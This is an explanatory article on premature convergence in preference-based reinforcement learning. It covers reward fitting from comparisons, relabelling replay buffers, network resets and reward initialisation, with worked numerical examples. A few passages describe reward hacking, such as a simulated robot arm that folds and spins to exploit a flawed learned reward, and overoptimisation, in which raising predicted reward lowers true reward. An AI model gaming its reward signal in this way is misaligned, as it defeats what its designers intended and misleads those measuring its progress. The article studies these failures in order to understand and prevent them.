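# Premature convergence in preference-based reinforcement learning, and refitting the reward to recover from it

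## Learning a reward from comparisons while the agent trains

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent on a reward function learned from people's comparisons of its behaviour. In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as the program controlling a simulated robot, learns by trial and error. It observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts it adjusts its policy, the rule that picks an action in each state, to collect as much reward as it can. Normally somebody has to write the reward function by hand, and for many tasks nobody knows how. For example, very few people could define a good backflip as a formula over joint angles, although most can recognise one.

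In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person only has to watch two short clips of the agent and pick the better one. A program fits a reward function to many of these choices, and the agent trains on that reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled this method up to deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They taught Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do repeated backflips using 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

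The agent trains on the reward function while people are still correcting it, and the clips they judge come from the agent. An early mistake in the reward can therefore steer the agent into a poor routine, and clips of that routine may not expose the mistake. This problem is called premature convergence. The remedies are mostly to refit the reward as more judgements arrive and, sometimes, to reset parts of the agent's networks.

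### The training loop

One pass through the loop goes like this:

1. The agent acts in its environment under the current policy, and the program records the states and actions.
2. The program cuts short stretches of behaviour, called segments, out of the record and shows them in pairs to a labeller. A request to compare two segments is a query, and the answer is a label.
3. The program fits a reward model, usually a neural network that predicts a reward for any state and action, to the labels collected so far.
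4. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise the predicted reward, and the agent goes back to acting.

Christiano and colleagues ran these steps in parallel. Later systems more often pause policy training to collect a label batch (a group of queries answered together), update the reward model, and then resume training. In the 2017 work, clips lasted one or two seconds, and the paid labellers took three to five seconds to answer an average query. Labellers could also declare a tie or decline to compare the clips, and the program discarded the queries they declined.

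Labels need to be collected throughout training because, as the policy changes, the agent reaches states that the early clips never showed. A reward model fitted only to early clips captures part of the task and misses the rest. Christiano and colleagues tried the simpler method of collecting all the labels before training, and it worked badly. On the video game Pong, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not score any, so the volleys were very long.

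### From labels to a reward

A label is a choice between two segments, and a reward is a number for a single step. The usual bridge between them is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise contests into scores. Write $\hat r$ for the reward model and add up its predictions over each segment. The probability that the labeller prefers segment A to segment B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^A_t, a^A_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^A_t, a^A_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^B_t, a^B_t)}$$

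where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$. Only the gap between the two totals matters. Chess ratings have the same property: the difference between two players' Elo points gives the odds of one beating the other.

Fitting the model means choosing $\hat r$ so that the labels actually collected come out as probable as possible. In practice that means minimising the cross-entropy loss,

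$$L = -\sum \big[\, y_A \log P(A \succ B) + y_B \log P(B \succ A) \,\big]$$

with the sum running over all labelled pairs. Here $y_A = 1$ and $y_B = 0$ if the labeller chose A, the reverse if the labeller chose B, and both are one half for a tie.

For example, a reward model might predict rewards of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 for the three steps of segment A, a total of 1.2, and 0.1, 0.0 and 0.1 for the three steps of segment B, a total of 0.2. Then $P(A \succ B) = e^{1.2}/(e^{1.2}+e^{0.2}) \approx 0.73$. If the labeller picks A, the loss is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$, and training widens the gap between the totals a little. If the labeller picks B, the loss is $-\log 0.27 \approx 1.31$, and training narrows the gap, with a gradient with respect to the gap that is almost three times as large (0.73 against 0.27). The label applies to the whole segment and doesn't show which step earned the preference,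 so it takes many overlapping comparisons to work that out.

People also make mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random. This changes the 0.73 above to 0.71. More importantly, it caps predicted probabilities at 0.95, so one careless answer cannot produce a very large loss.

People may not judge clips by summed reward at all. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) compare a car speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit with a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. Summed reward favours the car about to crash. They proposed scoring clips by regret, or how far the behaviour departs from the best available, and found that it predicted their human labels better than summed reward did. Nearly all the systems described below still use summed reward.

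Under this formula, adding 5 to the predicted reward of every step adds 250 to the total for each 50-step segment, so the difference between two such segments, the predicted probabilities and the loss all stay the same. Comparisons between segments of equal length therefore determine differences in reward but not its zero point. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predictions to average zero. This is harmless if all episodes have the same length, because every policy's total reward changes by the same amount, but it can change which policy is best if the agent can end an episode early. Knox and colleagues describe a task with a reward of −1 for each step until the agent reaches a goal. If the reward is shifted to +1 per step, the best policy is to avoid the goal forever, even though every comparison between segments of equal length stays the same.

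The *size* of a difference in reward can be inferred from labels only if the labeller sometimes makes mistakes. If a labeller prefers segment A to segment B 73 times in 100, the Bradley–Terry model implies a gap of 1.0. If the labeller always picks the better segment, the labels show only the order. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this for unlimited data in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They also showed that the reward's zero point can be recovered if the labeller can compare segments of different lengths, including a single step against an empty segment, though real labelling interfaces rarely allow this.

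Real labels are also scarce, and each carries little information. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, point out that a binary comparison supplies a single bit, and that a labeller shown two poor segments can at best call them equal, with no way to say that both are bad. This matters a good deal when the agent is already stuck in a mediocre routine, because the labeller ends up ranking mediocre clips against one another.

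A few hundred bits cannot determine a neural network, so most systems train an ensemble of several reward models. Christiano and colleagues used three, each trained on its own random resample of the labels. The program normalised their outputs separately before averaging them, because each model has its own arbitrary zero. The program can then direct its queries to where the three disagree, since the reward is uncertain there. The researchers called this way of choosing queries a crude approximation and found that on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random. Agreement between the models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they all learn from the same pool of labels and a gap in the pool can mislead them all in the same way.

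### Why old rewards go stale

Many current algorithms use a critic and a replay buffer to train the policy to maximise predicted reward. The critic is a network that estimates the long-run reward of taking a given action in a given state, and the policy learns to choose actions with high estimates. The replay buffer stores past experience. Each entry holds a state, an action, the reward received and the next state. The algorithm trains on each entry many times, so it needs much less new interaction.

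For each entry drawn from the buffer, the algorithm moves the critic's estimate towards $r + \gamma V(s')$, where $r$ is the stored reward, $V(s')$ is the critic's own estimate of the discounted reward from the next state onward, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor just below one. This works well with a fixed reward function, but in preference-based training the reward function changes after every label batch. If the buffer holds a reward of 0.8 for some step and new labels have since brought the prediction down to −0.2, the critic still learns from 0.8. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an excess of 1.0 on a step that the agent repeats indefinitely adds up to an excess of 100 in the critic's estimate.

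Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by using algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, but these need far more of it. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) instead keeps the replay buffer and replaces every stored reward with the new prediction each time the reward model is updated. This takes some computation but no new labels.

In the PEBBLE locomotion experiments, segments were 50 steps long, and the agent received labels for up to 140 queries every 20,000 steps. An ensemble of three small networks supplied the reward, and a brief period of reward-free exploration preceded the first queries. On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 labels in all matched the same learning algorithm trained directly on the true reward. A version of the 2017 method fell short of its own true-reward counterpart even with 2,100 labels. When Lee and colleagues added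 PEBBLE's components one at a time on the four-legged walking task, relabelling alone brought a large improvement.

"True reward" means the benchmark's own reward function, which is hidden from the agent. In these tests, a script acted as the labeller and preferred whichever segment had the higher true reward. This lets researchers measure success exactly and repeat a run ten times. People are less consistent, so in *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built scripted labellers that imitate human failings. Some flip one answer in ten, and others give more weight to the end of a segment. Both PEBBLE and the older method often did poorly once the labels contained errors.

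Relabelling is still in use. *PRIMT* (2025), which takes its labels from large pretrained models instead of people, builds on PEBBLE and relabels the buffer whenever it learns a new reward model. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) describes a traffic controller that does the same. Relabelling has limits, though. The new rewards contain any errors in the current reward model, the critic's parameters reflect the old targets until further training changes them, and the buffer still lacks states that the agent has never visited.

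### Premature convergence and two failures that resemble it

Premature convergence here means that a policy settles on poor behaviour because it stopped exploring before the labels had corrected a wrong or incomplete learned reward. The concern dates from the start of the modern method, when Christiano and colleagues gave the reward model a head start on Atari games to make "irreversibly learning a bad policy" less likely.

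*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a case of premature convergence in a small grid world with tomatoes. The labels mostly favoured the behaviour of an existing reference policy over the agent's early attempts. Fitting the reward to those labels with the ordinary cross-entropy loss gave high reward to the steps the reference policy took. The agent then overvalued those actions and did not explore others that might have been better.

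Premature convergence usually develops differently from reward hacking, in which the policy exploits flaws in the reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as a regime in which raising the predicted reward strictly lowers the true one. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the gap between the two grows predictably with the strength of optimisation. In a typical overoptimised run, the true reward rises, peaks and then falls while the predicted reward keeps rising, so stopping earlier would have saved a decent policy. A prematurely converged run levels off at a low reward, often on both measures, and has no earlier good policy to go back to. A single flawed reward model can cause both problems in the same run.

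Agents also get stuck when the reward is correct. *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018) uses "premature convergence" in its older sense from general reinforcement learning, for a policy that becomes deterministic too soon. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same collapse in REINFORCE, one of the basic algorithms. The standard remedy is an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping the choice of action random. This may also help in preference-based learning, because a more varied agent gives the labeller more varied clips. But if the reward model scores the better behaviour low, the policy will drift away from it again until a label corrects the score. In a simulated study, researchers can check the cause by training the same agent on the true reward. If it still gets stuck, the learned reward is not the only cause.

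### Update, refit, reset, freeze

An update is any change to the reward model after a label batch. A refit is an update that re-estimates the reward from the stored and new labels together, starting either from the old parameters or from scratch. A few training steps on only the newest batch would be an update but not a refit. PEBBLE refits from the old parameters by continuing to train the same networks on samples from all the labels so far. Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, divide the states and actions into regions and give each region its own value, called a reward component. They recompute these values from the accumulated labels as new labels arrive.

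A reset returns some or all of a network's parameters to fresh random values and keeps the stored data. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated four-legged robot with nine updates for every step of experience, and it performed poorly. They then gave its replay buffer to a newly initialised agent, which soon approached the best possible performance. The reward was correct and the data were good enough, so the first agent failed because its networks had overfitted their earliest experience. A reset can fix this overfitting but not a wrong reward, because the fresh network will train towards the same wrong target. Fixing the reward requires a refit and, usually, labels on behaviour the labeller has not yet seen.

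Bewley and Lecue froze the reward after a set number of episodes, meaning they stopped updating the reward model while the policy kept training. In a lunar-landing task with one person giving the labels, they froze it after 100 episodes. The agent kept scoring well on the learned reward but gradually got worse on the true one, because the frozen model rewarded getting close to the ground at any speed.

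## How an early reward error becomes a settled policy

An error in a reward model can last as long when new labels keep arriving as it does when the model is frozen, which makes its errors permanent. If the reward model scores a good behaviour too low, the policy produces less of it, and the labeller gets fewer chances to correct the score. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes this in language models trained with preferences collected during training. After sparse feedback has wrongly marked a region of possible responses as poor, the policy may quickly sample it less, and the error can then persist for many rounds.

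### The loop in numbers

In a simple example, a robot has three possible behaviours: lying still (A), shuffling forward (B) and running (C). Their true rewards are 0, 1 and 3 per segment. The first labels cover A and B well, but C appears in only one query, against B, and the labeller picks B. A labeller who follows the Bradley–Terry formula with the true rewards would make this choice about 12% of the time, and a robot's first attempts at running may well look worse than its shuffling. The reward model fitted to these labels might then give A a reward of 0, B 1 and C −1.

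The agent chooses with a softmax policy, which turns learned rewards into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\hat r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\hat r_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how random the choice is. At a high temperature the policy picks all three behaviours about equally often, and at a low temperature it nearly always picks the behaviour with the highest learned reward.

| Behaviour | True reward | Learned reward | Share at temperature 1 | Share at temperature 0.2 |
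|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 24% | 0.67% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 67% | 99.3% |
| C | 3 | −1 | 9% | 0.0045% |

At temperature 1, the error does little harm. In a batch of 100 queries, the labeller sees 200 segments, and about 18 of them will be C. The chance that none of them is C is less than one in a hundred million. About 16 of the queries will compare C with A or B. The labeller will usually pick C, so the next refit will raise its score.

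At temperature 0.2, C would turn up on average once in 11,000 queries, so the chance that the same 100 queries include it is about 0.9%. Nearly 99 of them compare one shuffle with another. With PEBBLE's 1,400 labels, the whole budget in the locomotion experiments described above, the chance of seeing C would be about 12%.

A single label for C over B would cancel the early mistake. With one label each way, the best-fitting reward gap between the two is zero, so the policy would pick B and C equally often, and the next batch would contain dozens of comparisons between them. The error lasts because the agent has to wait so long for that label.

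If the 100 queries come while the temperature is still 1, their labels repair the reward before the policy commits to it. Once the policy has committed, the same number of queries almost certainly changes nothing. The policy can commit even if nobody lowers the temperature, because only the ratio of reward to temperature matters. Learned rewards five times as large at temperature 1 give exactly the probabilities in the last column. A reward model's outputs can grow this way as it fits more labels, unless the program rescales them.

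The example unrealistically treats the three behaviours as separate. A neural network scores states and actions, and running shares many of these with shuffling. Labels that favour a faster shuffle over a slower one may raise the predicted reward for running before anyone has seen the robot run. They may also lower it, if the fastest shuffles tend to end in a fall.

### Why so many labels leave the error in place

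At the low temperature, the learned reward has almost no error on average over the actions the agent takes. *RIME* (2024), which introduces a method for learning from noisy labels, proves that if the learned reward is off by at most $\delta$ on average over the states and actions the policy visits, the critic's estimate is off by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ on average over the same states and actions, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In the example, C's score is wrong by 4, but the policy chooses C with probability 0.000045, so $\delta$ is about 0.00018. If the agent faces this choice at every step with $\gamma = 0.99$, the critic's average error is at most 0.018. The theorem guarantees nothing about behaviour the policy avoids, such as choosing C, which accounts for all of the error in the example.

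Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) proved in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* that a learner can stay in this position forever. They studied a greedy learner, which always takes the option with the highest estimated reward and never explores on purpose. They define a decoy as a wrong reward function that ranks an inferior option highest but gives that option its correct value. The learned rewards in the example are a decoy, since they rank B highest and B's reward really is 1. If a decoy exists and the learner starts with one sample of each option, there is a positive, though possibly very small, probability that in every later round it takes the option the decoy ranks highest.

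The same paper proves that the greedy learner succeeds if prior knowledge rules out decoys. For example, if the designer knew that the best behaviour earned 3, observing a reward of 1 for B would show that a better behaviour existed. Slivkins and colleagues state this result for learners that observe numerical rewards. It is harder to use with comparisons of equal-length segments, because these comparisons determine only differences in reward. A difference of 1 between A and B is compatible with B being the best behaviour.

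A softmax policy never drops an option completely, so an early error can last for a very long time but not for ever. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) calculates how long for Online DPO, which trains a language model directly on comparisons of its own outputs, with no separate reward model. A parameter $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the starting policy and acts much like a temperature. For a choice between two actions, the paper shows that with some starting policies, there is a constant probability that every policy trained over up to $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds falls short of the best by at least 1/8. That is about 260 rounds for $\beta = 0.02$ and about 134,000 for $\beta = 0.01$. This is a worst case, in which the starting policy gives the better action very little probability. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration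 in RLHF* (2025) makes the same point about any method that relies on the policy's own randomness to find good behaviour.

In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, the organisation theorists Denrell and March (2001) described a related pattern, which they called the hot stove effect after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too. A learner corrects its overestimates because it keeps trying the options it overrates, but its underestimates persist because it avoids the options it underrates. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that this bias can arise even without complete avoidance. In one of his examples, a learner draws two payoffs from a distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then draws ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. Although the learner simply averages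 its samples, its final average is −0.14 in expectation and falls below zero 59% of the time. The bias fades as samples accumulate, which matches the harmless case at temperature 1.

The asymmetry is weaker when learners receive comparisons instead of the payoffs that Denrell's learners observe, because overestimates can last too. Suppose that the reward model gives lying still a reward of 3 instead of 0. At temperature 0.2 the robot lies still nearly all the time, so nearly every query compares two motionless clips. A numerical score would expose the mistake immediately, but these comparisons cannot. The program has to pair a new clip with something different, such as an older clip of shuffling. Many programs draw queries from older experience, though *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) observes that these queries often show behaviour the current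 policy no longer visits and so contribute little to its learning.

### Missing comparisons and damaged networks

In the example, the robot keeps shuffling because no label shows that running is better. A robot might also keep shuffling because its networks can no longer learn from its stored experience, even if that experience contains everything it needs. The true reward levels off at a poor value in both cases, but the first needs new labels on the neglected behaviour, while the second needs a reset or some other repair to the networks.

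In the example, resetting the policy and the critic would have no lasting effect, because running would still be worth −1 and the new policy would go back to choosing it 0.0045% of the time. Resetting the reward model as well wouldn't help, because the only label on running favours shuffling, and a new reward model fitted to the same labels would again rank running below shuffling.

Immediately after the reset, the fresh policy picks all three behaviours about equally often, so queries made then would include plenty of running. The new labels, rather than the reset, would then correct the error. On a real task, even this chance to query running may not exist, because a randomly initialised network controlling a robot's joints will make the robot twitch on the floor and is very unlikely to make it run.

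The best-known evidence for damaged networks comes from two experiments by Nikishin and colleagues in which a simulated four-legged robot has to run. They used soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm with a critic, a policy and a replay buffer, and the agent received the environment's own reward throughout.

The first experiment tested how much harm early data can do. Normally the algorithm updates its networks once per step of experience. In what they call heavy priming, the researchers let one agent collect 100 steps, updated it 100,000 times on those steps, and then returned to normal training. After almost a million new steps, the agent still had not recovered. Nobody would train an agent like this in practice, but the researchers also found milder versions of the problem at update rates that people do use.

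The second is the buffer-transfer experiment described earlier, in which a fresh agent given a failed agent's replay buffer succeeded, on average over ten runs.

The researchers also describe a more extreme case, in which an agent had to swing up a pole on a cart and earned a reward only for success. It made no progress, although roughly 2% of the trajectories in its buffer reached the goal, over 400 times as often as the robot did in the example runs. Periodic resets solved the problem, so the researchers concluded that the fault lay in optimisation rather than exploration.

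Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) later disputed that explanation in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*. They repeated heavy priming on a task in which a simulated finger spins an object, collecting 1,000 random samples and then making 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates. More priming delayed learning for longer, but recovery was possible. The critic's estimates had grown to extreme values, even for the states and actions it was training on. An overfitted network should get those right, so overfitting poorly describes what went wrong. The researchers traced the growth to overestimated values for actions missing from the data, which momentum in the optimiser then amplified. When they rescaled the critic's internal features to a fixed length, an agent primed with 100,000 updates began to learn straight away.

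Nikishin and colleagues' finding of no recovery therefore covers only about a million steps on one task, and the damage may be a runaway critic instead of a memory of early experience. The damage also varies by task. In *Fisher-Guided Selective Forgetting*, Falzari and Sabatelli (2025) tracked how sensitive an agent's networks were to changes in their parameters. On the four-legged task, sensitivity rose sharply early on and then declined, which they interpret as characteristic of the problem. They did not find this pattern on a swimming task. The buffer-transfer result still shows that the data were usable, whatever had happened to the first agent's networks.

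### What changes when the reward is learned

Two preference-based systems, PEBBLE and the one by Bewley and Lecue, train with soft actor-critic and a replay buffer, so their critics can go wrong in the same way. These critics may even be more vulnerable, since their targets shift every time the reward model is updated, though none of these experiments tested that.

The finding that a failed agent's data are good enough does not carry over easily to preference-based learning. In the experiments by Nikishin and colleagues, every entry in the buffer held a correct reward, so a fresh agent could recognise good behaviour wherever it appeared. In preference-based learning, the buffer holds the reward model's predictions. If 2% of the segments showed the robot running, each with a reward of −1, a fresh agent with healthy networks would learn to avoid running. Although the states and actions in the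 buffer would be adequate, the rewards would be wrong, so the reward model would have to be corrected before a reset could help.

The reward model might also develop a primacy bias of its own, because it is a network trained repeatedly on a small set of labels, starting with the earliest ones. Some agents learn a world model, a network that predicts what the environment will do next, and *Mind the Model, Not the Agent* (2023) locates the primacy bias of such agents in the world model. The reward model has a similar position in preference-based learning, but this is only an analogy.

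The closest direct evidence comes from Tien, He and colleagues' *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They fitted a reward model to 52,326 comparisons of a simulated robot arm reaching for a target. The model predicted 96.6% of held-out labels correctly, but the agent trained on it succeeded in only 10% of trials, compared with 83% for an agent trained on the true reward. The arm had learned to fold up and spin. This is reward hacking, since the reward model scored the spinning too high, but a follow-up experiment is relevant to the feedback loop. In each round, the researchers compared ten trajectories from the latest policy with one another and with the original trajectories, added the labels to the data, and continued training both the reward model and the policy. After 50 rounds, the policy still performed poorly.

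Missing comparisons do not obviously explain that result, because the new queries compared the agent's current behaviour with a varied collection that included near-expert attempts. The reward model, which kept its parameters from round to round, may have failed to learn from the new labels, or it may have learned from them and the policy found a new flaw each time. Training a reward model from scratch on the final set of labels, as a counterpart to the buffer-transfer experiment, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

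### A learned penalty that narrowed exploration

Bewley and Lecue describe a run in which an early penalty visibly shapes a policy. In their RoboCar task, a simulated car has to drive around four obstacles to a goal whose position changes each episode. They collected 620 labels from 62 people, who compared recordings of an earlier agent. They fitted a reward function to these labels, then trained five new agents on it for 1,000 episodes each.

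The learned reward correctly gave its highest value to positions close to the goal. Elsewhere, it reflected incidental patterns in the recordings. The car always started facing right, so most successful recordings showed it driving straight ahead, and the learned reward penalised leaving a central strip of the arena. Many successful cars had also turned away from the goal to get around an obstacle, while many unsuccessful ones had driven straight at the goal and become stuck. As a result, a car in the strip and far from the goal earned more reward for facing away from the goal.

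Bewley and Lecue followed one of the five agents through training. By episode 50 it had learned to avoid two reward components with negative values. From then on it explored less and largely settled into two components with moderate positive values. Its visits to the high-reward area around the goal increased until about episode 700 and then declined. Two episodes near the end both ranked in the top tenth by learned reward, although the car drove to the goal in one and straight ahead, away from the goal, in the other.

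Here the best outcome had the highest learned reward, whereas in the running robot example the learned reward ranked the best behaviour last. Early penalties elsewhere were still enough to keep the agent from pursuing the best outcome consistently. Errors in the reward for the steps leading to an outcome can therefore do as much harm as errors in the reward for the outcome itself.

The case covers only one half of the loop, in which a learned penalty narrows a policy. Bewley and Lecue fixed the reward before training these agents, so the case cannot show a narrowed policy depriving the labeller of the comparisons that would remove the penalty. It is also a single run. The researchers expected that labelling during training would have helped, because a person could have marked down the odd driving as soon as it appeared. When they did collect labels during training on this task, they used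 a script that judged by the true reward. The resulting agents did almost as well as those trained on a reward fitted beforehand to the script's labels. That comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of labelling during training, because the script's labels had also worked well when collected entirely in advance.

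## Setting up the first reward before policy training

As the running robot example showed, a reward error is easiest to correct before the policy starts to act on it. Before policy training, a designer can collect labels on early behaviour, make that behaviour more varied, or choose the reward model's starting values. Some of these steps use labels, and others need only computation.

### Labels from a random policy

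The simplest way to get a first reward is to let an untrained policy act at random and collect comparisons of its behavior. Christiano and colleagues collected 25% of their comparisons this way in simulated robotics tasks. With a budget of 700 labels, that is 175 comparisons, which take 9 to 15 minutes at three to five seconds each. On Atari games, they collected 500 of about 5,500 comparisons from a random policy. They estimated that 5,000 labels took five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, so the first 500 cost less than $4.

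On Atari, they then trained the reward model for 200 epochs, or passes through the labels, before the policy began to learn. This head start, mentioned earlier, was a precaution against settling permanently on a bad policy. Without it, the policy would have started by maximising the arbitrary output of an untrained network. Pre-training the reward model needs computation but no extra labels. Christiano and colleagues tested six changes to their method, but none removed this step, so its effect is unknown. The first labels influenced the Atari reward model only temporarily, because it trained on only the latest 3,000 labels.

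A random policy reaches few states and rarely does anything coherent, so the labeller often has to compare two clips of a robot falling over. Clear instructions help a little. For Hopper, Christiano and colleagues told labellers to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further right or, if the clips tied, the one in which it was higher. A labeller can rank two falls by this rule, but the ranking provides little information about how to hop well.

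Forcing a choice between two poor clips may even do harm. In the B-Pref experiments, Lee and colleagues compared scripted labellers on a four-legged walking task. Agents did better when the labeller skipped pairs in which both clips scored poorly than when it always picked the higher-scoring clip. This result covers all of training, though, not just the first queries.

Random clips are more useful when the labeller can compare them with something different. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* starts with a hand-written reward and compares the agent trained on it with a reference policy, which normally comes from a few human demonstrations or imperfect rules. Using a randomly initialised policy as the reference instead hardly changed performance. The researchers concluded that the reference policy needs to cover states and actions that the agent neglects,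 but doesn't need to be good at the task.

### Exploring before the first query

PEBBLE improves the first queries by letting the agent explore before anyone labels anything. During this stage the agent earns an intrinsic reward, meaning one that the program computes from the agent's own experience without any reference to the task. Lee and colleagues chose a reward that encourages high state entropy,

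$$H(s) = -\mathbb{E}\,[\log p(s)]$$

where $p(s)$ is the probability that the agent visits state $s$. Entropy is highest when the agent spreads its visits evenly. A program can't easily compute $p(s)$ for a robot with continuous joint positions, so PEBBLE uses the distance to nearby stored states instead:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{k} \rVert$$

Here $s_t^{k}$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of $s_t$ in the replay buffer. The reward is 0.69 if that neighbour is at a distance of 2, and −2.30 if it is at a distance of 0.1. As the agent revisits a region, the stored states there become denser and the reward falls, so the agent moves on. The program also divides the reward by a running estimate of its standard deviation to keep the reward's scale steady.

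Varied behaviour makes the first label batch more informative. Suppose one random segment in 1,000 shows the robot taking a proper step. A batch of 50 queries contains 100 segments, so the chance that the labeller sees a proper step is about 10%. If exploration raises the share to one in 20, the chance rises to over 99%.

In the PEBBLE experiments, this exploration stage lasted 10,000 steps. It used no labels, but the program had to compare each state with everything in the buffer. On the four-legged walking task, adding exploration to relabelling made the agent learn faster and perform better at the end of training. When Lee and colleagues added exploration to their version of the 2017 method, that method improved on two of the three walking and running tasks.

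Some recent methods still start this way. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), which gets its labels from a model that interprets images, begins with an entropy-driven warm-up that neither queries nor trains a reward model. Other recent methods skip this stage. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) trains a policy directly on comparisons, and without pre-training it performed about as well as PEBBLE on five robot-arm tasks. The two methods differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that PEBBLE would do as well without its exploration stage. *UBP2* (2026) also starts without earlier experience or a pre-trained reward model, and uses uncertainty to guide exploration during training.

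The entropy reward doesn't depend on the task, so a robot arm may explore many postures without touching the object it is supposed to move. *PRIMT* therefore adds clips of purposeful behaviour to the buffer before training. A language model writes a plan for the task and turns it into code, and running the code from different starting positions produces the clips. They don't have to be good, since they only give the labeller (here a set of pretrained models) something to compare with the agent's early attempts. In tests on two robot-arm tasks, leaving the clips out slowed early learning and led to more undecided comparisons, but barely changed final performance. The method saves human labels but requires running a language model.

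### Uneven starting rewards

A reward model produces rewards even before it has seen a label, and these depend on its random initial parameters. *Data Driven Reward Initialization for Preference based Reinforcement Learning* (Verma and Kambhampati, 2023) examines these starting rewards in a small grid world where an agent has to walk from one corner to the opposite one. Standard initialisation draws the network's parameters uniformly from a range, but the resulting rewards are patchy, with peaks at arbitrary squares. Three random seeds produced three quite different reward maps. The agent did much better when the map happened to favour the goal than when it favoured other squares.

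Labels correct the reward network's predictions for states that the labelled clips visited, but its predictions for other states may stay close to their arbitrary initial values, which then bias which clips the labeller sees next.

Verma and Kambhampati's remedy is to make the starting rewards uniform. The agent first explores for 15 episodes, as it might do anyway under PEBBLE. The program then fits the reward model to predict the same non-zero constant, 0.4 in their experiments, for every state the agent visited. This happens once, needs no labels and takes little computation. After that, the reward model trains on labels as usual.

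On a 7-by-7 grid, this start gave a higher average return than four other initialisations. Its results also varied less between runs than those of any other except all-zero weights. All-zero weights also produce a uniform reward, but those agents performed poorly. A plausible reason is that a typical network with all its weights at zero cannot learn from comparisons. Its hidden units output zero, so the labels produce no gradient for the weights. Adjusting the output bias doesn't help, because comparisons of equal-length segments can't distinguish between constant rewards. For the same reason, the difference between a constant reward of 0 and one of 0.4 is unlikely to explain the poor performance.

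The evidence for the method is limited. Verma and Kambhampati averaged only three runs on the 7-by-7 grid, and their only other test was on a 15-by-15 grid, where the method also beat a standard initialisation. A scripted labeller judged every comparison by distance to the goal. These tests don't show whether uniform rewards would help a robot with dozens of joint positions and speeds, where 15 episodes cover only a tiny fraction of the possible states. Fitting every model in an ensemble to the same constant would also remove much of their initial disagreement, which some programs use to choose queries.

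### Losing the gains at the hand-over

Exploration also produces a policy that can move in varied ways, but the policy can lose this ability as soon as training on the learned reward begins. *RIME* traces the loss to how PEBBLE switches between the two stages. PEBBLE keeps the explored policy but resets the critic, whose estimates are for the intrinsic reward. It then fits a reward model to the first batch of labels and trains the new critic on that model. If some of the labels are wrong, the reward is biased and so is the critic. The policy follows the critic and forgets much of what it learned while exploring, which later queries then have to restore. *RIME* reports the resulting drop in performance on two walking tasks in which 30% of the labels were wrong.

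*Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only* (2025) found a similar problem outside preference-based learning. A pre-trained policy paired with a random critic performed poorly and failed completely on hard tasks. Initialising the critic with 5,000 steps collected by the policy helped, but not enough to get the best results. A random critic can therefore damage a good policy even without noisy preference labels.

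RIME warm-starts the reward model by training it to predict the intrinsic reward while the agent explores. The program first subtracts the mean intrinsic reward, divides by three standard deviations and clips the result to between −1 and 1, the range of the reward model's output. When the program switches from the intrinsic reward to the reward model, the critic and the reward model both reflect the same reward, so the program can keep the critic as well as the policy. This takes extra computation but no labels. However, the reward model starts out favouring unfamiliar states over progress on the task, and training on labels has to correct this.

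RIME combines the warm start with a filter for wrong labels. At each update, the filter leaves out labels whose probability under the current reward model is below a threshold that changes during training. It reverses any label whose probability is below 0.001. The filter depends on a reasonable reward model, which is a second reason for the warm start. If an early error had put running 7 points below shuffling, a correct label preferring running would have a probability of about 0.0009, and the filter would reverse it. The error could then survive even after the labeller had seen the better behaviour and chosen it.

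The researchers tested the two parts separately. The table gives averages over five runs on a walking task, scored by true reward per episode, and a robot-arm button-pressing task, scored by success rate.

| Method | Walking, 10% wrong labels | Walking, 30% wrong | Button, 10% wrong | Button, 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 749 | 431 | 93.1% | 22.0% |
| With warm start only | 821 | 483 | 92.7% | 25.8% |
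| With filter only | 688 | 457 | 97.2% | 64.7% |
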